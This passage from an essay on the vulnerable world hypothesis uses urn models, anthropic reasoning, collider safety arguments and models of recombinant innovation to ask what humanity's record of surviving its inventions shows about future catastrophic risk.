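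Simpson claims that a doomsday result also holds under the self-indication assumption (SIA), and he estimates the risk of a global catastrophe at 0.2 per cent a year. In his model, planets are urns and observers are the numbered balls in them. Someone pours all the balls together and draws one with a low number, which favors a universe with many small urns. He assumes that the likely total number of observers is the same however large the civilizations are, so smaller civilizations must be more numerous.

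The same assumption would change our example. If we count one population before the first draw and one after the 100th, and require the same total for both urns, urn B would need 1.46 million civilizations instead of a million, of which 536,000 would survive. SIA would then put urn B at 35 per cent, as SSA does with the same people in its reference class. But it is hard to see why more dangerous inventions should mean that more civilizations start. If the number that start doesn't depend on what they later draw, SIA gives 27 per cent.

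## Is there evidence about black balls that our survival does not distort?

Yes, because even people who believe in the anthropic shadow apply it only to outcomes that would have left no observers. We would still be here if an invention had killed a fifth of humanity, or if something had destroyed another society or a distant star.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation far below extinction, so people could have survived one and recorded it. Suppose history contains 1,000 draws and none brought devastation. By the rule of three, the chance that a draw brings a survivable devastation is then probably below 0.3 per cent. Conditioning on our survival does not change this limit, because survivors could have had such a devastation in their past.

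To say anything about fatal draws, we need to know how common they are compared with survivable devastations. If survivable ones outnumber fatal ones ten to one, the upper limit on the share of draws that are fatal is 0.03 per cent. At that limit, there would be a 74 per cent chance that none of the next 1,000 draws is fatal. This estimate doesn't depend on whether the absence of fatal draws is itself evidence.

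The weak point is the ratio of fatal to survivable black balls. We can't get it by counting, because the record contains neither kind, so we have to think about how inventions could kill. If fatal balls outnumbered survivable ones ten to one, the limit on fatal draws would be 3 per cent, which is not reassuring. Ten to one seems reasonable for weapons like the easy nuclear bombs in Bostrom's story, since even the pessimistic version leaves survivors. But an experiment that destroys the planet kills everyone or no one, so the absence of lesser devastations is not evidence about how likely such an experiment is.

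Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, recommend a similar check on risk estimates in general. If a model of some catastrophe also predicts smaller, more common disasters, we can compare that prediction with those that have happened.

The evidence is still partly distorted for the most severe survivable catastrophes, because after one that killed 99.9 per cent of people, the survivors might not keep records or ask questions about probability for a very long time.

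### Other peoples and other species

We can also look at what happened to others. European ships and weapons ruined many indigenous peoples, and Bostrom adds that the technological superiority of *Homo sapiens* probably contributed to the extinction of the Neanderthals and Denisovans. These cases show that inventions can destroy whole populations. But a black ball destroys the civilization that makes it, and in these cases the makers prospered. The cases are better evidence of what happens when groups with unequal technology meet, which can't happen to humanity as a whole unless it meets somebody from elsewhere.

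Easter Island and Mesa Verde come closer to being black balls, if Diamond is right that people there ruined themselves by cutting down their forests. But a great many societies have felled trees and survived, so the color of a ball can depend on where people draw it. We also can't use these two cases to estimate how often societies ruin themselves, because Bostrom picked them for having collapsed. We would also need to count the societies that could have ruined themselves and didn't.

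Bostrom also suggests treating evolutionary adaptations as inventions. Biologists have studied evolutionary dead ends, which are changes that help a species at first but later lead to its extinction. A species that adapts to a narrow niche, for example, may lose the traits it would need anywhere else. Inbreeding among social spiders and self-fertilization in some flowering plants may also be dead ends. Our own lineage had to survive for us to exist, but other lineages could have died out, so their fates are fair evidence. They make it believable that something useful now can be ruinous later, but they are a poor guide to how often human inventions work that way, because a spider can't notice the danger and change course.

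### The date of the Earth's formation

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) looked for evidence about cosmic catastrophes that doesn't depend on our planet's survival. They began with objects whose destruction would not have affected life on Earth. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in the past 4.6 billion years, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old.

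This doesn't help with vacuum decay. The bubble of destruction would expand at the speed of light, so nobody could see what it had destroyed elsewhere until it reached them. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

Suppose that such a catastrophe strikes any given region of space on average once every τ years. The chance that a region escapes for a time t is then e^(−t/τ). If τ is a billion years, a planet that formed five billion years before the Earth was about 150 times as likely as the Earth to last until observers evolved on it. Nearly all observers would therefore live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. We don't need to know how long observers take to evolve, because a longer wait lowers the chance by the same factor for every planet.

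Tegmark and Bostrom combined this with an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date. If τ were less than 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5 per cent of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as the Earth. If τ were less than 1.1 billion years, fewer than 0.1 per cent would. They concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years. This result depends on the assumption that we are typical observers and, as Ord and colleagues point out, on a complex model of planet formation.

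Tegmark and Bostrom's bound doesn't cover inventions. It applies only to dangers that have nothing to do with human activity and would permanently sterilize a planet, whereas nuclear war and engineered microbes become possible only after somebody develops the technology. If inventions usually destroyed civilizations, they would do so at the same stage on planets that formed early and planets that formed late. The typical observer's planet would have formed no earlier than if inventions were harmless, so we can't use the Earth's late formation to tell the two cases apart.

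### Cosmic rays and the Moon

If an invention copies something that already happens in nature, we can test that one ball without drawing it by checking whether the natural version has caused a disaster.

Physicists used such evidence to assess the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), an accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States that smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert the nuclei it touched into more of the same matter until it had consumed the Earth. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, replied that theory made this very unlikely and that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had been causing similar collisions for billions of years. They estimated that iron nuclei in cosmic rays had struck iron nuclei on the Moon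 about 10²⁸ times without destroying it, while RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years.

They used the same argument against vacuum decay, counting about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions whose effects would have reached us by now. This count has the survival problem, because nobody would be here if one of those collisions had set off a decay. Tegmark and Bostrom offered their bound to address this. Since natural collisions should trigger any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, they put the yearly risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹². The Moon's survival is less affected by this problem, provided that its destruction would not have destroyed the Earth too.

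The Moon is also an imperfect test because a cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so a strangelet would fly off at nearly the speed of light and might break up before it stopped, whereas RHIC's beams meet head-on and could leave one almost at rest. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, wrote that even if none broke up, the Moon's survival would limit the risk over five years only to about one in a thousand. If nearly all the strangelets made on the Moon broke up, even that limit would disappear. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some strangelets from those collisions would end up inside new stars and make them explode, but astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years.

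The physicist Adrian Kent described ways these arguments could fail in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000). If only gold striking gold can make strangelets, the Moon gives no useful limit, because such collisions are too rare there. The argument from supernovae fails if strangelets typically last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years, because they could then destroy the Earth but would decay in space before reaching a star. More generally, Kent argued that observations can't set a limit on the risk without assumptions about physics, and that we must be at least as sure of those assumptions as we want to be of the limit.

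His other criticism concerned what the limits meant. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he multiplied them by the world's population, then about six billion. The table shows the results for the limits that Jaffe and colleagues got from the Moon and the one that Dar and colleagues got from supernovae.

| Evidence and assumption | Highest chance of disaster in ten years | Expected deaths at that chance |
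|---|---|---|
| Moon, if iron striking iron at lower energies is a good model | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon, if heavy nuclei like gold striking iron at lower energies are a good model | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon, if iron striking iron at RHIC's energy is a good model | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon, if only gold striking gold counts | No useful limit | No useful limit |
| Supernovae | 2 in 100 million | 120 |

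Kent argued that the limit from supernovae was not reassuring by itself, because nobody would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. He estimated that matching the strictness of British policy on radioactive waste would require a limit of around 10⁻¹⁵ a year. He also pointed out that Dar and colleagues had wrongly written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At their own limit, the chance of disaster over that time would be about 63 per cent. Jaffe and colleagues had at first described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but after Kent's criticism they removed such remarks and said that they relied on the theoretical arguments.

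In a note added in 2015, Kent pointed out that the limits from the Moon assume that cosmic rays would have made one dangerous strangelet there on average. The Moon would then have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size. A 95 per cent confidence limit corresponds to an average of three strangelets, as in the rule of three, so the limits should be three times as high.

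These figures are upper limits, so they don't show that the risk was large, and Kent wrote that the true risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct. But Ord and colleagues add that any such argument may contain a mistake. If a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the overall risk is about one in a million. The supernova argument has around 30 steps, and even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would give the whole argument about a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong.

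The Large Hadron Collider, built after RHIC, raised fears of microscopic black holes. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, argued that if such black holes could swallow the Earth quickly, cosmic rays would also have produced black holes that destroyed white dwarfs, the dense remnants of dead stars, even faster. Yet astronomers know of white dwarfs that are billions of years old. Ord and colleagues considered this safety case stronger than RHIC's because the white dwarf evidence was needed only if two theoretical arguments failed. The comparison has to be repeated for more powerful machines, as Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) did for a proposed successor in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*.

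Bostrom notes that the air held about 4,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the Cambrian period, roughly ten times today's level, and complex life still evolved. That is evidence against an extremely sensitive climate, although we could not have found ourselves in a world where life had failed to evolve. Most inventions have no natural counterpart that could provide such evidence. Chlorofluorocarbons, for example, are industrial chemicals that are also powerful greenhouse gases, but they don't occur in significant amounts in nature.

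*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) makes the same point about ice-nine, a fictional form of ice that freezes any water it touches. Such a substance could be easy to make even if it had never formed naturally, because water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that chance would have produced almost none of them in billions of years. Someone who understood water could go straight to the dangerous arrangements. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains. Fire would be unknown there, so the inhabitants would see no reason to fear it, but anyone who learned to make a little oxygen and a hot spark could set the whole surface alight. He did only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example shows how a long natural record can miss a danger that is easy to trigger.

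### The silent sky

Other civilizations, if there are any, may have drawn black balls of their own. In *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1978), the astronomer Carl Sagan guessed that the Milky Way holds about a million civilizations capable of radio astronomy. Nobody had detected one, and some scientists had begun to suspect that such civilizations destroy themselves. Sagan thought this despair was "quite premature." He suggested that we might be unable to recognize the signs of a far more advanced society, just as isolated peoples in the Amazon can't detect the radio traffic around them. Other civilizations might be leaving us alone on purpose or have lost interest in travel.

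The search had also covered fewer than 1,000 stars. Sagan's guess of a million civilizations meant one for every 250,000 stars, so the chance that those stars included a civilization was at most 0.4 per cent. Finding no signal was therefore almost no evidence against his guess.

Near the end of the same essay, however, he wrote that if a comprehensive search failed, the most likely explanation would be that societies destroy themselves before they can build powerful transmitters. This doesn't fit well with his list of reasons why others might be hard to detect, but it makes more sense given his belief that intelligent life is common. Suppose that either many civilizations last and transmit, few ever arise, or many arise and destroy themselves, and that a thorough search would miss the lasting ones 10 per cent of the time. If the three possibilities are equally likely at first, a failed search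 raises the probability of self-destruction from 33 to 48 per cent. If we doubt that civilizations are rare and start at 60, 5 and 35 per cent, it rises from 35 to 76 per cent.

The absence of signs of other civilizations doesn't help us choose between self-destruction and rarity, because both predict it equally well. Which is more likely depends on how easily life and intelligence arise, so discovering that life began separately on Mars would make the absence more worrying. Civilizations that last but keep quiet would also explain it, and allowing for them lowers the probability of self-destruction.

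Selection effects can also distort evidence from the sky. If a civilization had spread through the Galaxy and taken over the Earth long ago, we would probably never have evolved, so we shouldn't expect to find one that did. Signals are subject to a different selection effect, because we could hear only from civilizations that lasted long enough to transmit. A single message would prove, as Sagan thought, that a civilization can survive its dangerous period, but we couldn't infer from it how many others had failed.

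## What if dangerous inventions tend to come late, or are sought first?

Like survival, the order in which inventions arrive can make a clean record misleading. If dangerous inventions tend to come late, people would have had a long run of safe draws even from a bad urn. If people look for dangerous inventions first, the same run is better evidence of safety than the earlier figures suggest.

### Why the order of the draws matters

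Every calculation so far has relied on exchangeability, the condition that any two sequences of the same length with the same number of black balls are equally probable. We can check whether we believe this about inventions by asking whether, before any draws, the 5th ball is exactly as likely to be black as the 5,000th, as exchangeability implies.

We used the condition in the ten-ball urn when we said that the black ball was equally likely to come at any of the ten places. Broad used it when he assumed that the hand was equally likely to touch each counter. Laplace's rule uses it by giving each draw the same unknown chance p. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a converse, that if an endless sequence of draws is exchangeable, its probabilities are the same as if every draw had the same fixed but unknown chance p.

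The condition still holds when drawn balls aren't put back. Each white ball drawn from the ten-ball urn makes the next one more likely to be black, but the black ball is still as likely to come third as eighth. The condition fails when something about a ball affects how soon people draw it.

Two of Bostrom's refinements have this effect. He writes that the urn must be "highly tubular", because some technologies have to emerge before others come within reach, and we are unlikely to find a society that uses both jet planes and flint axes. The first simple stone tools, for example, came more than two million years before compound ones such as a blade tied to a bone handle, according to the dates in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019). He also suggests that the balls have different textures, which give clues to their color before anyone pulls them out,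 so somebody who feels a suspicious ball can let go of it or pull harder.

### A heavier or lighter black ball

We can quantify this by giving the balls weights. Suppose the urn holds N balls, one of them black. Each white ball has weight 1, the black ball has weight w, and the chance of drawing a ball is its share of the total weight still in the urn. If w is 1, the draws are exchangeable. If w is 10, we are ten times as likely to draw the black ball as any particular white one, and if w is 0.1, we are a tenth as likely.

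After n safe draws, R white balls remain, and the chance of missing the black ball on the next draw is R/(R + w). Multiplying these chances over the first n draws gives approximately

(1 − n/N)ʷ

for the chance that the black ball is still in the urn. For whole-number weights we can get the same result with tickets. Give each white ball one ticket and the black ball w tickets, and draw tickets instead of balls. The black ball comes out with the first of its tickets, so it stays in the urn only if all w of them do. With ten tickets and half the urn drawn, the chance is one half multiplied by itself ten times, or about 1 in 1,000. A lone black ball with a weight of 10 is therefore as hard to miss as ten ordinary ones.

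The table assumes that people have drawn half the balls in the urn, that every ball drawn so far was safe, and that "no black ball" and "one black ball" were equally likely at the start.

| Weight of the black ball | Chance that it is still in the urn | Bayes factor for no black ball | Probability of no black ball | Chance of drawing it in the next twentieth of the urn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 52 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
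| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 67 per cent | 3.3 per cent |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024 | 99.9 per cent | 0.06 per cent |

Never having drawn a black ball is almost no evidence against a light one. But a light ball also tends to be drawn late, so in the last column the ordinary ball is more dangerous than either of the others. A black ball with a weight of 0.1 has an even chance of still being in the urn when only a thousandth of the balls remain.

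Half the urn is a generous estimate of how much we have drawn. If we have drawn a tenth, the Bayes factors are 1.01, 1.11 and 2.9, and even with the heavy ball, the probability that the urn has no black ball is only 74 per cent.

These figures come from *Wallenius's noncentral hypergeometric distribution*. Fog (2023), in *Biased Urn Theory*, warns that a different distribution, Fisher's, is often called the noncentral hypergeometric distribution too. In Wallenius's model, people take the balls one at a time and the balls compete, so a heavy ball gets another good chance on every draw. In Fisher's model, what happens to one ball is independent of what happens to the others. Fog compares Wallenius's model to catching fish one at a time with a rod, and Fisher's to leaving a big net in a lake until the next day.

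His example is an urn with one red ball of weight 1,000 and a thousand white balls of weight 1. The chance that the red ball escapes ten draws is about 1 in 1,000 with the rod and 1 in 11 with the net. For inventions, if half the urn has been drawn and the black ball has a weight of 10, the net would leave it behind 1 time in 11, so the Bayes factor would be 11 instead of 1,024 with the rod.

Wallenius's model, which corresponds to fishing with a rod, is probably the better fit. Bostrom's crowd of prospectors, all reaching in at once, sounds more like fishing with a net, but each generation of inventors reaches in again for whatever the last one missed, and Fog notes that many small catches with a net give nearly the same result as a rod.

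### Black balls out of reach

In a tubular urn, the black balls might lie only below a depth that nobody has reached. The chance of a clean record is 1 whether or not the urn contains black balls, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the draws so far give no evidence about what lies below that depth.

This matters even if we aren't sure of it. Suppose we give a probability of one third to any black ball in the urn still being out of reach. A clean record then has a likelihood of at least one third even if the urn holds a black ball, so the Bayes factor in favour of an urn without one can't exceed 3. If we start from even odds, no number of draws from the top of the urn could make us more than 75 per cent sure that it holds no black ball.

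RobertHarling (2020), in *A toy model for technological existential risk*, applied Laplace's rule to Bostrom's urn. His estimated chance of drawing a black ball in the next century ranged from 1 per cent, counting one draw a year over the past 10,000 years, to 90 per cent, counting draws by economic output since 1750. He then considered that the black balls might be "further down the urn" and was unsure whether this should raise or lower his figures. Later draws would be more dangerous, and an early record without black balls would be less informative and so less reassuring. Both points seem to raise the figures. They would fall only if the next century's draws also stayed above the dangerous layer.

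The same problem comes up in software testing. In a 2015 mailing-list discussion, *Paper on Software Reliability and the Urn Model*, one contributor described a fault that appears only in atmospheric conditions that arise once in a hundred years. Ten years of testing would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it, even if the testers ran the software for millions of hours. The contributor compared such faults to black balls clustered in a hard-to-reach part of the urn.

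For inventions, this means counting only the draws made after the dangerous layer came within reach. Suppose that happened in 1945. If we treat each year as one draw, Laplace's rule gives a 45 per cent chance that the next century will be safe, compared with 99 per cent if we count all 10,000 years. If we instead treat each invention as one draw and assume that the total doubles every 25 years, the correction hardly matters, because about 89 per cent of all draws so far have come since 1945. Leaving out the rest lowers the chance of a safe century only from 6.3 to 5.6 per cent.

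### Does great destructive power need advanced knowledge?

The main reason to expect a low weight, or a deep layer, is that great destructive power may depend on knowledge that takes a long time to acquire. Nielsen points out that the Hiroshima bomb would have seemed implausible to somebody who had never heard of nuclear weapons. It worked by bringing together two inert lumps of material, each small enough for one person to carry. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the US armed forces at the end of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry but still said that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen thinks people had to understand relativity, particle physics and branching processes before the idea was believable.

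Such weapons are expensive because nobody knows an easy way to make the fissile material, not because of the energy they release. At 5 cents a kilowatt hour, the electricity equivalent of a one-kiloton explosion costs about $50,000, while Nielsen puts the cost of a modern thermonuclear bomb at only about $8,000 per kiloton, in 2023 dollars. If there is an easy way to make fissile material, it probably lies deeper in the urn than the bomb itself.

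Some kinds of ruin need no advanced science, however, as Easter Island may show. Ideologies and ways of organizing people, which Bostrom also counts as inventions, may not need it either. People could have drawn such balls for thousands of years, so the long record of not drawing one is better evidence against them than against anything that depends on modern physics or biology.

### Armies, markets and cautious inventors

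Armies deliberately look for destructive inventions, so never having drawn a black ball counts for more. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and the United States used the bomb 12 years later, after a project that cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, and Bostrom writes that even without spies it would have needed only another year or two. He estimates that humanity has spent well over $10 trillion, in 2018 dollars, on the capacity to destroy itself with nuclear weapons.

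But an army wants a weapon that it can control and that its enemies can't easily copy. A bomb that anybody could make from glass and a battery meets neither condition, though a military laboratory might find one while looking for something else. Armies do want a weapon that would let them safely destroy an enemy's whole arsenal. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet as saying that during part of the Cold War the United States could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew where they all were. A single value of w for every black ball is therefore too simple. It should be high for weapons that would give an advantage to whoever strikes first, and perhaps ordinary for accidents, which nobody is looking for.

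Profit can raise the weight too. Bostrom imagines a technology that saves each user a small share of their income but devastates civilization if half the world's people use it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt that many. Inventors are always looking for ways to save people money, so they could find a ball like this quickly.

Caution should lower the weight, but there is little evidence that it has. Szilard persuaded some colleagues not to publish on nuclear fission, but others wanted to publish or thought openness sacred. More recently, some scientists tried to hold back results about avian flu, and the controversy may have drawn more attention to them. Bostrom describes the scientific ethos as a duty to extract every ball as quickly as possible and show it to everyone. He adds that we might never hear of a successful attempt to suppress a discovery, so the known cases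 could make caution look less effective than it is.

A warning can also lead people to a dangerous invention. The American weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he didn't want to describe it. According to Nielsen, the physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and carried out the design. Nielsen suspects that something similar happened with artificial intelligence, where early warnings seem to have inspired several people to found leading companies.

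### Chance and informed search

Nielsen's argument about ice-nine compares blind chance with informed search, and the comparison suggests how large the weight could become. He was answering people who reason that ice-nine can't be easy to make because, if it were, it would have formed by chance long ago and nobody would be here to discuss it.

By a rough calculation, chance would have tried only a tiny fraction of the ways water molecules can be arranged. The oceans contain about 5 × 10⁴⁶ water molecules. If each had tried a new arrangement with its neighbors a trillion times a second for four billion years, there would have been about 10⁷⁶ tries. A cluster of 100 molecules, each of which could point in any of ten directions, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, so at most about one in 10²⁴ of them could have occurred. Nielsen doesn't claim that ice-nine is likely to exist. He argues more generally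 that dangerous weapons usually come from searches guided by understanding, not from chance.

The same black ball could therefore be light while people work by trial and error and very heavy once they know what to look for. Suppose that its weight was 0.1 while people drew the first 45 per cent of the urn and has been 10 for the 5 per cent since then. The chance that it is still in the urn is

0.55⁰·¹ × (0.50/0.55)¹⁰ ≈ 0.36.

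Starting from even odds, the clean record raises the probability of no black ball to 73 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for an ordinary ball. Yet the chance of drawing the black ball in the next twentieth of the urn is 17 per cent, while no constant weight gives more than 4 per cent. The long safe period came while the ball was hard to find, so it is poor evidence about the risk once the ball is easy to find. Understanding also helps people avoid a dangerous ball, but that works only if everyone who could find it chooses to avoid it.

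### What could tell us the weight?

Fog explains that we can measure an urn's bias by counting how many balls of each kind people draw from it. He recommends putting the balls back, which makes the estimate simpler and more accurate. We can do neither with black balls, because we have drawn none to count and a single one could end the experiment.

The best substitutes are dark gray balls, such as nuclear weapons and nerve gas, and we could start by looking at when people drew them. Suppose again that people have drawn half the urn. If dark balls have an ordinary weight, about half of those drawn so far should have come in the later half of the record. If they have a weight of 10, only about 6 per cent should have, because people would have found most of them early. A very low weight raises the share only to about 58 per cent. So we could detect a high weight from the timing, but we could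 hardly tell a low one from an ordinary one. If nearly all the dark balls came late, no constant weight would explain it, and we should suspect depth or a weight that has risen.

Whether dangerous inventions tend to come late depends on how we count draws. Measured in years, the atomic bomb came very late, since 1945 is more than 99 per cent of the way through 10,000 years of invention. But if the total number of inventions doubles every 25 years, the bomb came only about 11 per cent of the way through the draws made so far.

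We could separate weight from depth by measuring how long each invention took to appear once its prerequisites were available. If weapons took less time than harmless inventions of similar difficulty, that would suggest a weight above 1. If people left dangerous ideas alone for longer, that would suggest a weight below 1. We could measure depth by comparing how many earlier discoveries each kind of invention needed. Both methods would still require extrapolating from dark gray balls to black ones, and the extrapolation is largest for technologies that armies would not want.

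Until somebody does this work, we can only average over the possibilities. Suppose we consider weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 equally likely, and people have drawn half the urn. If there is a black ball, the average chance of a clean record is then 0.48, so the Bayes factor for no black ball is about 2.1, close to the result for exchangeable draws. If the urn does hold a black ball, the clean record also lowers the probability that its weight is 10 from one third to less than 0.1 per cent, and raises the probability that its weight is 0.1 from one third to 65 per cent.

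## What if inventions are linked, or the urn changes as we draw?

If inventions are linked, 1,000 draws without a black ball can provide as little evidence of safety as 20 independent draws. If each invention makes others possible, people can keep drawing safely forever without getting closer to emptying the urn.

### Balls on strings

Bostrom suggests imagining strings or elastic bands between some of the balls, so that drawing one pulls out others. The idea of a nuclear chain reaction, for example, led to both the reactor and the bomb. A string only affects when balls come out, so their colors could still be independent. But linked inventions often rely on the same materials or physics, so they may also be safe or dangerous for the same reasons.

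Suppose that 1,000 inventions, all safe, belong to 20 families of 50, and that every member of a family has the same color. Drawing one member reveals the color of the other 49, so drawing those adds no evidence. By the rule of succession, the next family has a 1 in 22 chance of being black. If we treated the inventions as independent, the same rule would give the next invention a 1 in 1,002 chance of being black.

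These figures conflict less than they seem to. If one invention in 50 keeps opening a new family, the average invention has a 1 in 1,100 chance of being black even if all inventions in a family share a color. But all of the risk comes from inventions that open new families, each of which is 45 times as likely to be black as the independent count implies. The difference matters most when new families start to appear faster. If the next 1,000 inventions open 100 families instead of 20, the chance that they are all safe is 21/121, or 17 per cent, while the independent count still gives 50 per cent.

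Real families would share a color only loosely. Statisticians describe such cases by an *effective sample size*, the number of independent draws that would carry the same information. For n draws in families of m, it is about

n/(1 + (m − 1)r),

where r is the correlation between the colors of two members of a family. With families of 50, a correlation of only 0.1 reduces 1,000 draws to about 170. The formula measures how precisely we can estimate an average, so it is only a rough guide when no black ball has turned up.

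### An urn that refills

So far we have assumed that every ball was in the urn from the start. According to the economist W. Brian Arthur, people build every new technology from existing ones, and each can then become part of others. In *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, Arthur uses the example of the triode, a vacuum tube to which the inventor Lee de Forest added a third electrode in the early 1900s. De Forest wanted it to amplify radio signals, but it didn't do so by itself. In 1911 and 1912 several engineers combined it with other components to make a working amplifier. Further combinations led to radio broadcasting and, through logic circuits, to early computers. Arthur adds that if technologies had appeared in a different order, people would have built different ones from them. Our record of drawing no black balls may therefore not be a sample from a fixed set.

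*Recombinant Growth*, by the economist Martin Weitzman (1998), turned the idea into a model of growth in which researchers cross old ideas to get new ones, much as plant breeders cross varieties. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example that starts with 100 ideas. They can form 4,950 pairs, and if 1 per cent of the pairs are useful, researchers who test them all gain 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untested pairs, which yield another 61 ideas at the same rate. The table continues the example with rounded figures, and its last column applies Laplace's rule, counting every idea so far as a safe draw.

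| Round | Ideas so far | Useful pairs still to find | Share of the useful ideas within reach that people have drawn | Chance that the next ball is black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 49 | 67 per cent | 1 in 102 |
| 1 | 149 | 61 | 71 per cent | 1 in 151 |
| 2 | 210 | 110 | 66 per cent | 1 in 212 |
| 3 | 320 | 280 | 53 per cent | 1 in 322 |
| 4 | 600 | 1,300 | 32 per cent | 1 in 602 |
| 5 | 1,900 | 15,700 | 11 per cent | 1 in 1,902 |
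| 6 | 17,600 | 1.5 million | 1 per cent | 1 in 17,602 |

Under Broad's assumptions, the share in the fourth column is almost exactly the probability that no ball within reach is black. Between rounds 1 and 6, the run of draws without a black ball becomes more than 100 times as long and the next draw looks much safer, but this probability falls from 71 per cent to 1 per cent.

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use a similar model to explain the Industrial Revolution. They argue that people have combined and modified goods in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and that this was certain to produce a long period of slow change followed by a sudden takeoff. If they are right, the share of the urn that people have drawn has probably been falling for some time.

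Nobody could keep testing every pair for long. If each test cost $1 million, the whole output of the US economy in 2020 would have paid for 21 million tests, but round 6 requires 153 million. Weitzman's main conclusion is that there will be more than enough potential ideas, so growth is ultimately limited by our ability to turn them into usable ones.

A growing urn weakens the claim that anyone who keeps drawing will eventually pull out the black ball. Suppose that from round 6 on, people draw useful ideas one at a time and at random, and each new idea adds further pairs. A particular black ball already within reach has about a 99 per cent chance of never being drawn, because the urn grows much faster than people empty it. But the new balls may include black ones. The risk on each draw depends on the share of black balls, so growth doesn't reduce it if new balls are as likely to be black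 as old ones.

### One refilling urn, step by step

Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, propose an urn in which one novelty leads to others. A color in their model stands for a kind of thing, such as a word, a song or an invention, and has nothing to do with danger. Each draw has three steps:

1. Take a ball at random and note its color.
2. Put it back with ρ more balls of the same color.
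3. If that color has never come up before, also add ν + 1 balls, each of a brand-new color.

Suppose that ρ is 4, ν is 2 and the urn starts with balls A, B, C and D. Somebody draws B and puts it back with four more Bs. Because B is new, they also add balls E, F and G. The urn now holds 11 balls of seven kinds. Six of the kinds have never been drawn, so the chance that the next draw is new is 6/11. If B comes up again, they add only four more Bs and the chance falls to 6/15. If E comes up instead, they add four more Es and three new kinds, and the chance is 8/18.

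When ν is 2, each novelty uses up one new kind and adds three. After D novelties, people have drawn D of the urn's 4 + 3D kinds, a share that rises toward one third but never reaches it. In general, the limit is 1/(ν + 1). In a closed urn, the Bayes factor for no black ball against one black ball grows without limit as the share drawn approaches 100%. In this growing urn, if the black ball is equally likely to be any kind now in the urn, the factor can't exceed 1.5 when ν is 2, or 1.11 when ν is 9, however long the record gets.

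The model also separates using an invention from making one. With these settings, a million draws produce only about a thousand kinds, because people mostly draw what they already know. Only the first draw of each kind corresponds to a draw from Bostrom's urn, since an invention used a million times is still one ball.

Tria and colleagues compared the model with the words in books, the songs people played online, edits to Wikipedia and the tags people gave to web pages. In all four data sets, the number of kinds grew more slowly than the number of draws, as the model predicts when ρ is greater than ν. Doubling the draws increased the number of kinds by about 37 to 72 per cent. The researchers suggest that the model could also apply to technology, but none of these data sets consists of inventions.

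Their second version groups related balls into families. Balls related to the last one drawn keep their full weight, and all others get a lower weight, 0.3 in one of their simulations. If 10 balls in 100 are related to the last, this raises the chance that the next ball comes from the same family from 10 to 27 per cent. *The dynamics of higher-order novelties* (2023) describes how each batch of new balls forms a group related to the ball that triggered it. Related items came in clusters in the Wikipedia and music data. If inventions cluster in the same way, a long run of safe draws may cover only a few families.

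### A black ball that means novelty

Other urn models of innovation contain a "black ball" unrelated to Bostrom's. In 1984 Fred Hoppe described an urn that starts with a single black ball, which can weigh more or less than the colored balls added later. Whoever draws the black ball puts it back and adds a ball of a new color, while whoever draws a colored ball puts it back with another of the same color. Marengo and Zeppini, in *The arrival of the new*, call the black ball a "mutator" because drawing it creates something new.

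If the black ball weighs θ and each colored ball weighs 1, the chance that the nth draw is black is

θ/(θ + n − 1).

When θ is 1, the chance of drawing the black ball from Hoppe's urn on the 1,001st draw is 1 in 1,001. This is easily confused with Laplace's 1 in 1,002 after 1,000 safe draws, but Hoppe's number measures how rare novelty has become, not whether a new thing would be safe. The first draw from his urn is always black, and the first 1,000 draws include the black ball about seven times on average.

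Hoppe's urn produces novelties too slowly to match most real records. Loreto, Servedio and colleagues (2017) explain in *Dynamics on expanding spaces* that one novelty in this urn does nothing to bring about another. Marengo and Zeppini change this by adding another black ball whenever a new color does better than the average of the existing colors. In their simulations, clusters of innovation alternate with quiet periods in which the existing options compete.

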